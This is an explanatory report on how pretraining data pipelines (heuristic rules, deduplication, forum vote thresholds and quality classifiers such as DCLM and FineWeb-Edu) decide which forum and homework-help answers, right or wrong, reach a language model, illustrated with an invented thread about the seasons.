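# Web quality filters and what language models learn about truth and reasoning

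## What happens to a web page before a language model is trained on it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers feed it an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjust it to better predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). The text it first learns from is its pretraining corpus, most of which comes from the web. The main open source of web text is Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled web pages. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts the archive at around 250 billion pages.

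Before training a model, developers run the archive through a quality filter, which removes about nine tenths of it or more. A quality filter is any procedure that keeps or discards documents according to some measure of their worth as training text. Much of the web consists of people answering each other's questions on forums and homework sites. Some of those answers are wrong, and the filter determines which ones a model learns from.

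Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages for a family of models whose data the Allen Institute for AI has released in full. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from Common Crawl. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens from a more selective mix of synthetic math problems, question-and-answer pairs, worked reasoning, and web pages that had scored well for quality. About 6% of that mix was instructions with model answers, included to prepare for the later stages. A short third stage taught the model to handle longer documents. The result was a base model, which continues text fluently but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, usually by combining supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and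 reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check.

### A thread with two answers

In an invented thread on a small homework board, a student writes: "Why is it hotter in summer than in winter? It is for homework and I need a full explanation by tomorrow." The first reply, which has 41 likes, reads: "Summer is hotter because the Earth is closer to the Sun. The orbit is an ellipse, and we reach the near end of it in June. This is basic astronomy." The reply is wrong because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January.

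The second reply, which has 3 likes, reads: "I might be wrong, but I think it is the tilt of the Earth's axis and not the distance. The northern half leans toward the Sun in June, so the days are longer and the light falls more steeply." Its author then adds, on a separate line with no period at the end, "pretty sure we are actually farthest from the Sun in July". The whole reply is correct. The three posts total 101 words.

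### Extraction, address and language

A crawled page arrives as HTML, the code a browser uses to display it. An extraction program pulls out the main text and tries to drop the menus, headers and advertisements. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, chose a program called trafilatura because it had done best in a comparison on news articles and blog posts, and found that it also worked well on other pages. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), a testbed for comparing training sets, preferred a faster program called resiliparse. Suppose the program keeps all three posts of the thread and the two like counters, and drops everything else.

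The address filter doesn't use a page's text, so Penedo and colleagues ran it before extraction. It combines a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, nearly all of them adult sites, with a score for suspicious words in the address. They also blocked Reddit, Stack Exchange, Wikipedia and other sites so that developers could add curated copies later without duplicating pages. The homework board isn't on any of these lists, and its thread passes. The filter would have removed the same three posts from Reddit, regardless of their content.

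Then a small classifier estimates from short runs of characters how likely the page is to be in English. RefinedWeb and Olmo 3 both require a score of at least 0.65, which the thread passes easily. Albalak and colleagues point out that a strict threshold can also remove pages in dialects that the classifier handles badly, such as African-American Vernacular English. By this stage RefinedWeb had removed just over half of Common Crawl's documents, mostly with the language test.

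### Rules that count words and symbols

The page then goes through a heuristic filter, a set of hand-written rules. Raffel and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, wrote one set for C4, a corpus of about 750 gigabytes made from the April 2019 crawl. Rae and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Language Models*, wrote another for the web text used to train DeepMind's Gopher model. Penedo and colleagues adopted the Gopher rules for RefinedWeb, Li and colleagues adopted that version, and Ettinger and colleagues followed Li's closely, so a corpus from 2025 still uses thresholds from 2021 or close variants of them.

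| Feature | C4 | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 5 sentences per page and 3 words per line | 50 to 100,000 words; mean word length of 3 to 10 characters |
| Line endings | Every line must end in a period, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | At most 30% of lines may end in an ellipsis |
| Symbols | No curly brackets anywhere on the page | At most one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words; at most 90% of lines may start with a bullet; 80% of words must contain a letter |
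| Vocabulary | No word from a list of obscenities; no line with the word "Javascript" | At least two of *the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with* |
| Repetition within a page | No rule | At most 30% duplicate lines; the commonest two-word phrase may fill at most 20% of the characters |
| English | Probability of at least 0.99 | English pages only |

The thread passes both sets of rules because it has seven punctuated sentences, 101 words and plenty of uses of *the* and *of*. C4's line rule then removes the like counters and the line about July because they don't end in a punctuation mark. The line about July is the one that flatly contradicts the first reply. The wrong answer stays whole because its author punctuated it properly. The rule doesn't favor errors, and if the two authors had swapped punctuation habits, it would have cut text from the wrong answer instead.

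Both sets of rules can remove correct answers. If the only reply had been "It's the tilt of the axis.", the page would have three sentences and 27 words, too few for either set. C4 also removes a whole page, good answers included, for one obscenity in a later post or for a curly bracket. Raffel and colleagues meant the bracket rule to catch program code, but people also normally type curly brackets when they write fractions in LaTeX, the standard typesetting notation for mathematics, so the rule can remove a page of algebra help.

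Penedo and colleagues added their own rules for individual lines. They delete any line that is a counter (such as "3 likes"), has only one word, contains only digits or is mostly in capitals. If these lines contain more than 5% of the page's words, the whole page is deleted. In the invented thread, the two counters make up 4 of 105 words, just under the limit, so both answers survive in full, including the line about July. If the extraction program had also left in three one-word user names, the share would be 7 of 108 words and the whole thread would be deleted. Deleting the counters also removes the text's only record of how many readers liked each answer.

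Albalak and colleagues write that heuristics "do not judge the quality or content of a document". Rae and colleagues deliberately avoided such judgments. They thought much social media text lacked context, coherence or substance, but they declined to train a classifier on approved writing because it might favor one demographic or erase dialects from the corpus.

### Removing duplicates

The same text often appears at many web addresses. To find near-copies, developers split each document into overlapping runs of a few tokens and compare the sets of runs. They usually measure the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct runs two documents share divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined. Rae and colleagues removed one of any two documents that scored above 0.8.

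Comparing every pair of documents in a corpus of billions would take far too long, so developers use MinHash. It condenses each document into a series of numbers, built so that the chance of two documents matching on any one number equals their similarity, *s*. Penedo and colleagues computed 9,000 numbers per document from runs of five tokens, split them into 450 groups of 20, and counted two documents as duplicates if all the numbers in at least one group matched. The chance of this is 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰, which is 99.4% at a similarity of 0.8, 76% at 0.75, and about one in 2,300 at 0.5.

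Deduplication therefore removes a mirror site's copy of the thread. But it keeps another thread in which somebody else explains summer by the Earth's nearness to the Sun in different words, because the two threads share hardly any five-token runs. Whether it removes word-for-word copies of a single reply depends on the dataset. C4 keeps only one copy of any repeated three-sentence span, which would catch the wrong reply because it is three sentences long. RefinedWeb deletes repeated passages only if they have at least 50 tokens, and Olmo 3 only if they have at least 500 bytes, and the reply is too short for both. So most repetitions of a common mistake stay in the corpus as long as people put it in their own words or copy it in short pieces.

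It can also matter which copy is kept. A crawler may fetch a long thread once before a correction is posted and once after, and the two versions will count as near-duplicates. Penedo and colleagues kept one copy at random from each cluster of near-duplicates, while Ettinger and colleagues kept the most recently crawled copy, which is more likely to include late corrections.

### The score and the cut-off

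The Gopher and RefinedWeb teams did not judge quality any further. Li and colleagues, and Ettinger and colleagues, added a quality classifier, a small trained model that scores each document, in both cases by its resemblance to chosen examples. According to Albalak and colleagues, "high-quality" has no settled definition for pretraining text, but developers commonly use it for writing that people produced and probably edited, such as books and Wikipedia.

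Li and colleagues kept the top-scoring tenth of documents. The Olmo 3 team divided its web pages into 24 topics, ranked the pages within each topic, dropped the bottom 40%, and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

The thread gets a single score, so its two answers are treated the same way. If it scores near the top of its topic, the model may train on both explanations, the tilt of the axis and the nearness of the Sun, seven times each. If it scores near the bottom, both are removed. No program checks either reply against facts about the Earth's orbit between the crawl and the training run.

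### How much survives

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a random Common Crawl sample, about 670 million tokens from the DCLM pool, remains after such steps. Each applied alone, the English filter left 28.2% of the tokens, the Gopher repetition rules 45.3% and the stop-word rule 50.4%. The complete RefinedWeb-style cleaning left 13%. Deduplication and the quality classifier, which complete the recipe for the DCLM-Baseline corpus, reduced that to 2.1%. At full scale, the same recipe reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. The gap may be due to a small random sample containing fewer duplicates.

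Ettinger and colleagues report that their heuristic stage, which includes the address and language filters, cut 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion. Length limits removed 103.4 billion, symbol rules 56.5 billion and repetition rules 32.1 billion. The English filter, which they moved toward the end because it is slow, removed only 6.2 billion, presumably because the earlier rules had already caught most foreign-language pages. Deduplication then cut the total to 9.7 billion. They applied the quality score only after that, so the great majority of discarded pages were removed because of their length, characters or repetition.

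### From the filter to the finished model

A filter can affect a finished model only indirectly. It changes the mix of text, which changes the base model, and post-training then changes the model again. The filter's effect may fade or reverse at any of these steps. Ettinger and colleagues made three kinds of model from the same base: one that reasons at length before it answers, one that replies directly, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning. The three behave differently even though they share a filter. So when an assistant gives a popular wrong answer, we cannot tell from the error alone which step produced it.

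Sycophancy and calibration might change along this chain, as well as accuracy. Sycophancy is moving an answer toward what the user believes or wants without new evidence. Calibration is how closely a model's stated or computed confidence matches how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The invented thread bears directly on calibration, because its wrong answer sounds certain and its right answer sounds doubtful.

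The most direct way to test a link in the chain is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient, retrains the model, and compares the results. Training the base model takes more than 90% of the computing in a project like Olmo 3, so researchers run most ablations on small models. Some evidence supports this practice. Li and colleagues, who ran 416 baseline experiments with fixed training recipes, compared ten ways of curating data at several model sizes. Results for models with about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) correlated at 0.84 with results at 7 billion, and results at 2.8 billion correlated at 0.98. These correlations are for benchmark scores, and they don't show whether effects on calibration or sycophancy also carry over from small models to large ones.

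## Which forum, Q&A and homework-help text is let in, and do votes screen out wrong answers?

The filters that developers run on Common Crawl don't use like counts to judge answers. When developers deliberately add a forum, however, they work from an archive of the site's own records, which lists the votes on every post and, on some sites, marks the answer that the asker accepted. Several teams have built filters from these records.

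### Thresholds for votes, length and acceptance

Radford and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, built a corpus called WebText for OpenAI's GPT-2 model. They collected pages that users of Reddit, a large network of forums, had linked to in posts with at least 3 karma (roughly upvotes minus downvotes). They took the karma as a sign that people had found the link interesting, educational or just funny. They did not include the Reddit discussions themselves.

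Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus from the Allen Institute for AI, does contain Reddit discussions. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe how they filtered posts written between December 2005 and March 2023. They dropped comments shorter than 500 characters, opening posts shorter than 400, and anything longer than 40,000. Opening posts got the looser minimum because they had looked better on inspection. They also dropped comments with fewer than 3 votes (up minus down), for two reasons unrelated to accuracy: low-scoring comments tend to sit deep inside a conversation or to provoke emotionally charged exchanges.

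Soldaini and colleagues also discarded posts that moderators had removed, which may filter out some false answers on forums where moderators check accuracy. They used a blocklist to exclude posts from 26,123 forums that were banned or had a lot of adult content.

On Stack Exchange, a network of 186 forums that includes the programming site Stack Overflow, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. For the mid-training of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, kept a question only if it had an accepted answer and at least 3 votes, and they dropped answers with fewer than 5 votes. This left 1.26 billion tokens, about 2% of the mid-training mix. But the largest mix, of 300 billion tokens, includes every surviving Stack Exchange page four times and only about a fifth of the available high-quality web text.

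In *YuLan*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) describe a 12-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China trained on text that included Stack Exchange and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. For Stack Exchange, they kept answers with a score of at least 4, put the accepted answer first, sorted the rest by score and kept at most the first five per question, so the order of answers in the training text reflects the crowd's ranking. They chose the cut-off after reading random samples at each score level to check whether score matched quality, but they give no error rates. For Zhihu, they also rated each author by adding up the author's upvotes, thanks, bookmarks and followers.

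| Corpus | Forum text | Length | Votes | Acceptance, order or author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebText | Pages linked from Reddit | No rule stated | At least 3 karma on the post with the link | No rule stated |
| Dolma | Reddit | Comments of at least 500 characters; opening posts of at least 400; nothing over 40,000 | At least 3 on a comment | Every post is a separate document |
| OLMo 2, mid-training | Stack Exchange | No rule stated | At least 3 on the question and 5 on the answer | The question must have an accepted answer |
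| YuLan | Stack Exchange | No rule stated | At least 4 on the answer | Accepted answer first; at most five answers |
| YuLan | Zhihu | At least 200 Chinese characters, or 100 for favored authors | "A substantial number" of upvotes | Authors with high engagement |

Suppose the invented thread had appeared on these sites, with its likes as votes. Dolma would drop all three posts, since even the longest has only about 250 characters. On Stack Exchange, if the question had 3 votes and an accepted answer, the OLMo 2 rule would keep the wrong reply, which has 41 votes, and drop the right one, which has 3. YuLan's rule would do the same. An invented example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that whether an answer passes a fixed cut-off depends on how many people saw it as well as on what they thought of it. A correct answer to an obscure question may never get five votes. Walsh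 and colleagues applied the same cut-offs to all 186 forums, from the enormous Stack Overflow to sites with a handful of regulars.

How developers split a thread into documents also matters. Soldaini and colleagues trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on each of three versions of Reddit. One made every post its own document, another joined a thread's comments into a dialogue, and the third put the opening post and all its comments into one document. Separate posts gave the best results on their tests, which covered question answering and common sense, so Dolma uses separate posts. They suspect that the artificial formatting needed to join posts hurt the other two versions, but they did not investigate further. If a Reddit user writes a long wrong answer and someone else writes a long correction, a model trained on Dolma gets them as separate documents. Nothing in the text marks one as a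 reply to the other, unless the correction quotes the mistake.

### How homework help gets in

The homework-help sites Chegg and Brainly don't appear as separate sources in any of these corpora. If their pages are present, they came in with general web text, like the invented homework board. Olmo 3 has no separate Reddit or Stack Exchange source in pretraining either. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-and-answer data for the later stages, partly because there was too little of it for pretraining. They also found that these data have an outsized effect on test scores, making other sources hard to judge in an ablation.

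General programs for extracting web text often mangle formulas, so researchers have gone back to Common Crawl to extract mathematical pages separately, with the notation intact. Paster and colleagues (2023) built one such collection, *OpenWebMath*. The sites that contribute the most documents include Stack Exchange, Physics Forums, Math Help Forum and the homework-help site Socratic. OLMo 2's pretraining data includes 12.2 billion tokens from OpenWebMath.

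Ettinger and colleagues replaced it with FineMath, a larger collection of educational math pages. They took every page that FineMath's own classifier scored at least 3, a total of 34.1 billion tokens, and repeated pages until the collection filled 152 billion tokens of the training mix. On average, Olmo 3 trained on each page between four and five times, including any homework page with a wrong solution that scored at least 3. *IMU-1* (2026), a training recipe for small models, uses higher FineMath cut-offs of 3.7, 4.1 and 4.25 in its three successive stages. None of these cut-offs directly uses readers' votes.

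A more targeted method is to search the web for questions that already have answers. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) did this in *MAmmoTH2* to build WebInstruct, a set of ten million question-and-answer pairs. They started with pages from quiz and exam sites, trained a small classifier to recognize similar pages, and ran it over Common Crawl. A language model then extracted the questions and answers from the pages the classifier found, and other models cleaned up the pairs and filled in missing steps. The finished pairs no longer look like forum text, and a reader can't tell whether a teacher or a fellow student wrote the original answer.

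Some developers add exam questions directly instead of relying on crawled web pages to supply them. After training on 600 billion tokens, Zhu and colleagues' model still scored close to random guessing on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. They then added 1.25 billion tokens of Chinese exam questions and trained on them twice. They explain that multiple-choice questions are rare in ordinary text, so part of the benefit comes from practice with the format.

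### What the crawl can't reach

A public crawler collects what a site shows to visitors without an account. Chegg sells its worked solutions to subscribers, so a crawl may contain the question and a preview but not the answer. Brainly has been more open. *Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A* (Frens, Walker and Hsieh, 2018) reported that people regularly came across its archive through search engines. If a site later limits what visitors can read for free, newer crawls will contain less of it than older ones.

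So the homework help in an open corpus comes disproportionately from volunteers. Their answers aren't necessarily less accurate than paid ones, which can also be wrong. But because of this skew, we can't use one homework site's error rate to estimate the error rate of a corpus's homework text unless we know which pages the crawler reached.

For most commercial models, we can't tell which forum, Q&A and homework-help text is let in, or whether votes screen out wrong answers. Soldaini and colleagues point out that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their pretraining data, including its size and origin. Meta released Llama 2's weights but not its training data. The thresholds in the table come from the few teams that publish their filtering rules, and other developers may use stricter rules, looser ones, or none.

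Zhu and colleagues published their recipe, but they don't give the number of upvotes that counts as substantial on Zhihu or the level of engagement that makes an author trustworthy. They also describe the Stack Exchange score as running from 0 to 10, although on the site a score is upvotes minus downvotes and can be negative or in the thousands. They may have rescaled or capped it, and anyone reproducing their cut-off of 4 would need to know which.

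### Rewriting a thread into a clean question and answer

Olmo 3's mid-training data includes Reddit text rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Ettinger and colleagues chose subreddits (Reddit's individual forums) on academic subjects, paired opening posts with comments, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini turn each pair into questions in one of seven formats. The full set has 21.6 billion tokens, of which 5.9 billion went into the 100-billion-token mix. They also used rewritten material from the forums of Art of Problem Solving, a site for competition mathematics.

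Given the student's question and the reply with 41 likes, GPT-4o-mini would have to write a multiple-choice question with one correct answer. It might mark "the Earth is closer to the Sun" as correct, because the comment supports it. Or it might correct the mistake, since its training data explains the seasons in many other places. Either way, the second reply would lose "I might be wrong, but I think", because multiple-choice options don't usually include such hedges. Each question comes from a single comment, so the disagreement between the two replies would disappear or, at best, survive as two questions with different answers somewhere in the data.

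Ettinger and colleagues tested the rewritten set by training a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, and comparing the result with training on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. The mixture raised scores on multiple-choice tests outside science and mathematics by more than 2 points, and on MMLU by 3. These gains suggest that the rewritten questions aren't mostly wrong, but they are weak evidence about any particular misconception, because MMLU is also multiple-choice and some of the gain may come from practice with the format, as it did for YuLan.

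Yue and colleagues looked at errors more directly by having annotators compare 50 rewritten pairs from WebInstruct with the versions extracted from the web. The rewriting had improved 78% of the pairs, usually by adding steps or repairing the format, and had introduced false content into 10%. Because that 10% is only 5 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Even at 3%, a set of ten million pairs would contain about 300,000 with new errors. The annotators looked at correctness, format and intermediate steps, so their check did not measure what happened to hedges or how many of the original answers were wrong.

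When Ettinger and colleagues had the Qwen3 model rewrite the best-scoring part of FineMath, the text shrank from 9.6 billion tokens to 5.6 billion. Some of the missing 40% must be menus and small talk, but some may be second opinions or students' remarks that a step looked wrong. The token counts don't show how much of each was lost.

### Accepted, upvoted and insecure

Researchers, like developers, often treat votes as evidence of quality. *FreshStack* (2025), a benchmark for searching technical documents, keeps only Stack Overflow questions with an accepted answer, to select for high quality. *Understanding Usefulness in Developer Explanations on Stack Overflow* (2026) draws 59,398 answers from questions with at least 50 upvotes, on the grounds that such questions better reflect "community consensus". Claiming consensus is more careful than claiming quality, since a community can agree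 on something false. Testing whether votes separate right answers from wrong ones requires someone to judge the answers without seeing the votes.

For *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) collected groups of similar code examples from Stack Overflow and labeled each example as secure or insecure. Of 1,429 answers, 644 (45%) were insecure. The insecure answers had a higher average score than the secure ones, 14 against 5. They also had about twice as many views, and so more chances to receive votes, but that could explain only part of the gap. Average score divided by average views was still higher for the insecure answers, at 0.38 points per thousand views against 0.27. Reputation was only a partial safeguard, since 34% of the answers from highly reputed users were insecure.

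With averages like these, the OLMo 2 cut-off of 5 votes would tend to favor the insecure code. But the 45% isn't an error rate for Stack Overflow as a whole, because Chen and colleagues picked a subject in which code can run perfectly and still be dangerous. A programmer who pastes in an answer soon finds out whether it works but may never find out that an attacker could break it. In most programming, code that doesn't work is the more common problem, and votes and acceptance probably weed out a lot of bad answers.

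An answer can also be correct when people vote for it and wrong a few years later. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, examined answers that other users had called out of date. They estimated that 58.4% were probably already obsolete when posted. Only 20.5% were ever updated. The votes stay on the page, so an archive from 2024 can contain an answer whose high score dates from 2012, and a vote threshold doesn't distinguish old votes from new ones.

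Acceptance has a different weakness, because it is the verdict of one person who didn't know the answer when they asked. On a programming site, that person can at least run the code. A student who accepts an explanation of the seasons has no comparable test until the teacher marks the homework, and by then few people go back to change the tick. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of what people reward in seven fields, separates accepted answers from votes largely for this reason. It groups acceptance with the decisions of editors and patent examiners, where one decision-maker says yes or no. YuLan's rule gives this single opinion priority over any number of votes.

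### Early answers and early votes

Spangher and colleagues also compared 411,604 pairs of answers to the same question, apparently from the mathematics site of Stack Exchange. The earlier answer scored higher in 67.3% of pairs, and in 76.4% of those where the scores differed by at least 5. Length mattered far less, with the longer answer scoring higher in 52.9% of pairs.

Time could have this effect even if voters make no errors. Early answers have more time to collect votes, and people who know a subject well may answer faster, which would make speed a decent guide to correctness. But readers also tend to vote for answers that are already on the page when they arrive, and many never return to see a later, better one. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the order of the answers wasn't randomly assigned.

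In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) isolated the effect of a comment's first vote on a site where people share and discuss news. Over five months, as users posted 101,281 comments, the researchers gave a random selection a single upvote at the moment of posting, gave another random selection a single downvote, and left the rest alone. The three groups were equally good on average, so any later difference had to come from that first vote.

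The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had received the fake upvote, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. The fake downvotes did no lasting damage because other readers corrected them. Herding therefore inflates scores more than it depresses them. A minimum score, the kind of rule that Dolma, OLMo 2 and YuLan all use, would let through some posts that reached it only because of lucky early upvotes.

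It is less certain how far this applies to question-and-answer sites, because the comments were mostly opinions about the news and the effect varied by topic. The researchers found it in politics, business, and culture and society, but saw no clear sign of it in information technology. Readers who can check a claim may pay less attention to its score. If so, Stack Overflow should have less herding than a forum about diets or history, and a homework board might have more, because most of its readers came without knowing the answer.

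### Five stars on Brainly

Frens and colleagues studied how users rate answers on Brainly, which then had 80 million visitors a month. They recruited 55 adults who regularly answered questions there and examined 267 of their recent answers. Of these, 42.7% had no feedback of any kind, and only 43.4% had a star rating. Of the ratings, 87.1% were five stars and another 6% were four. A developer who required a minimum star rating would discard more than half the answers because they were unrated, and keep nearly all the rest.

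The researchers also paid crowdworkers to rate the same answers from one to five stars. Three people rated each answer, and their average had a correlation of only 0.23 with the ratings on the site. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) The correlation is low partly because ratings that are nearly all five stars vary too little to track much. The researchers also rated 50 answers themselves, as experts, using written criteria. Crowdworkers given the same criteria reached a correlation of 0.62 with the expert ratings.

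These figures suggest that ordinary people can judge homework answers tolerably well when they are asked to rate every answer, given criteria, and have their ratings averaged. A website's own voting does none of this, because people vote when they like, on the answers they happen to see, and for any reason. However, the study did not directly compare Brainly's stars with the experts' ratings, so the weakness of the stars is inferred from the crowdworkers' ratings.

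The 15 participants who were interviewed mostly saw five stars and the "thanks" button as confirmation that they had helped the asker. Some askers wanted an explanation, while others wanted something to copy. One participant, talking about putting effort and theory into an answer, said "They just like the answer". Only the asker can award "Brainliest", the site's mark for the best answer, and the many people who later find the page through a search usually leave no feedback.

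The expert ratings fit this account. On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 4.25 for meeting the asker's need and 4.16 for being understandable, but only 2.88 for giving the asker something to use on similar problems. So the answers tended to deal with the question asked but not teach much. The first rating combined accuracy with relevance and completeness, so we can't use it to work out what share of answers were wrong. The participants were also volunteers with a median age of 21, who may well write better answers than the average user of a site for schoolchildren.

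Brainly's moderators may improve accuracy more than its star ratings do. Frens and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a deletion rate as high as 30%, and infer that moderators consider a large share of answers inaccurate or irrelevant. A crawl contains those answers only if it captured them before moderators deleted them.

Some newer filters are designed to assess the content directly. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) uses a small language model to score web pages for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure, and keeps only pages above the median on all three. Unlike votes, these scores aren't affected by who arrived first or how many people were reading, but they depend on the scoring model's knowledge. Because the median is relative, half the pages pass the accuracy test however many of them are wrong. The filter would also give the homework thread one score covering both answers,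 whereas votes rate each answer separately.

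## How do quality classifiers score forum threads?

Forum threads from Common Crawl usually have no usable vote counts, so developers rank them with a quality classifier, as they do other web pages. Two of these classifiers are public and widely used. The one Li and colleagues built for DCLM scores a page by how much its wording resembles a set of instructions and popular Reddit answers. The other, from *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024), scores a page by its predicted usefulness for teaching children and is used to select the FineWeb-Edu corpus.

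### Resemblance to popular Reddit answers

Li and colleagues used fastText, a program for training small, fast text classifiers. They gave it 400,000 documents, half labeled as high quality and half as ordinary web text.

The high-quality examples included 100,000 from OpenHermes 2.5, a public collection of instructions and answers written mostly by GPT-4. The others came from r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. Each ELI5 example joined a question to its highest-scoring answer, with ties going to the longer answer. The question needed a score of at least 0, the answer a score of at least 5, and the thread at least three comments. Other developers use a vote threshold to decide which forum posts to admit, but here it helps define good writing for the whole web. The selection rules include no check on whether an answer is correct.

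The ordinary examples were a random sample from the team's copy of RefinedWeb. These pages had already passed the heuristic filters, and many are good.

The classifier stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each word and each pair of adjacent words. To score a page, it averages the vectors of all the words and pairs on the page, and converts the result to a probability:

h = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

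p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here v₁ to vₙ are the vectors of the page's words and word pairs, h is their average, and w is a vector of weights. To compute w·h, the classifier multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The score p is the estimated probability that the page belongs with the high-quality examples. It is 50% when w·h is 0, 88% when w·h is 2, and 12% when w·h is −2. Training adjusts w and all the word and pair vectors until p tends to be high for the high-quality examples and low for the others. Li and colleagues kept the tenth of pages with the highest p.

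Because w·h is the average of w·v₁, w·v₂ and so on, each word or pair contributes the same amount wherever it appears on the page. The score therefore barely reflects what a page claims. The correct reply in the invented thread contains the words "it is the tilt of the Earth's axis and not the distance". Changing this to "it is the distance and not the tilt of the Earth's axis" would make the reply wrong but keep all the same words. Leaving punctuation aside, only two pairs would change: "axis and" would become "distance and", and "distance The", which runs into the next sentence, would become "axis The". The thread has 101 words and 100 pairs, so 199 of the 201 items in the average would stay the same.

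For the same reason, a wrong answer among the ELI5 examples does less harm than one might expect. It raises the scores of pages that use its vocabulary, including pages that correct it.

Li and colleagues chose these examples because they led to better models. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on differently filtered data and averaged their results over 22 tests, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 100 means no errors. The average was 41.0 with OpenHermes and ELI5 as the high-quality examples, compared with 35.7 for Wikipedia alone and 37.5 for a more conventional mix of Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the average from 41.0 to 38.7. Li and colleagues tested OpenHermes and ELI5 together, so these comparisons don't show how much of the gain came from Reddit.

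Other developers have since adopted the classifier or its examples. According to *Gaperon* (2025), a report on English and French models, the OLMo 2 team filtered its web data with the DCLM classifier. *MiniCPM4* (2025), which describes models for phones and other small devices, lists OpenHermes and ELI5 among the positive examples for its filter.

For *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), researchers trained a fastText classifier on the same kinds of examples and looked at the pages it scored highest and lowest. Many pages that scored 0% were well written and resembled news articles, including a list of companies' donations during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many pages that scored 100% were noise. The researchers suggest that the classifier learned to treat news style as a sign of low quality because news is common in RefinedWeb but rare in OpenHermes and ELI5. OpenHermes also contains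 a lot of code and mathematics, which may explain why strings of meaningless symbols scored so high. The researchers were arguing for a rival filter and didn't count these cases, so it isn't clear how common they are.

### Points for educational value

Penedo and colleagues started from a language model's judgments. They had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct score 460,000 random web pages from 0 to 5, adding one point for each criterion that a page met:

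| Point | What the page must offer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, even if it is mixed with advertising or other irrelevant material |
| 2 | Some material that bears on education, though it may be superficial, disorganized or a poor match for educational standards |
| 3 | Coherent text that suits educational use and introduces key ideas from school curricula, though it may be incomplete |
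| 4 | Clear, consistent and highly relevant teaching material at grade-school level, like a textbook chapter with exercises and solutions |
| 5 | Outstanding material for primary or grade school, with detailed reasoning, an easy style and nothing off topic |

Llama also had to justify each score in up to 100 words. The prompt focuses on school-level teaching because the researchers didn't want Llama to favor highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts. None of the five criteria covers whether the page is correct.

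Scoring trillions of tokens with Llama would have taken far too much computation, so the researchers trained a small model to predict Llama's scores. An existing embedding model turns each page into a vector that represents its content. Unlike fastText's average, this vector depends on word order. A linear regression then multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results to get the predicted score. The researchers fitted the weights on 410,000 of the pages Llama had scored and tested the predictions on the other 50,000.

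They rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept pages with at least 3, so a raw prediction of about 2.5 was enough. At this cut-off, the small model's F1 score was 82%. F1 combines two rates: the share of pages the small model kept that had at least 3 points from Llama, and the share of pages with at least 3 points from Llama that the small model kept. It measures agreement with Llama, whose scores could differ from a teacher's. The filter kept 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in the FineWeb corpus, or about 9%.

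The invented thread could score above or below the cut-off. It should easily get the first point, because the seasons are a standard school topic. But the third point requires coherence, and the thread is three short posts that disagree with each other. The page might have looked more coherent if nobody had corrected the first reply. Llama might also deduct points for the mistake, although the prompt has no instruction to do so.

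### How much forum text each filter keeps

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two filters on the same 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text, which had already been through heuristic filters and deduplication. The researchers' labeling system, WebOrganizer, gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A large Llama model labeled a sample of pages, and the researchers trained small classifiers to imitate it on the rest.

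Forum text falls mainly into two of its formats. "Comment Section" covers comments under articles and blog posts, and discussion forums such as Reddit. The researchers had planned to separate the two, but merged them because the language models had trouble telling them apart. "Q&A Forum" covers sites with an explicit question-and-answer layout, such as Quora and Stack Exchange. The homework board could go in either. A Chegg page with its answer behind a paywall would probably go in a third format, "Truncated".

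The labels are imperfect. On pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, the small format classifier agreed with it 91.8% of the time overall, but only 80.5% of the time for the format where they agreed least.

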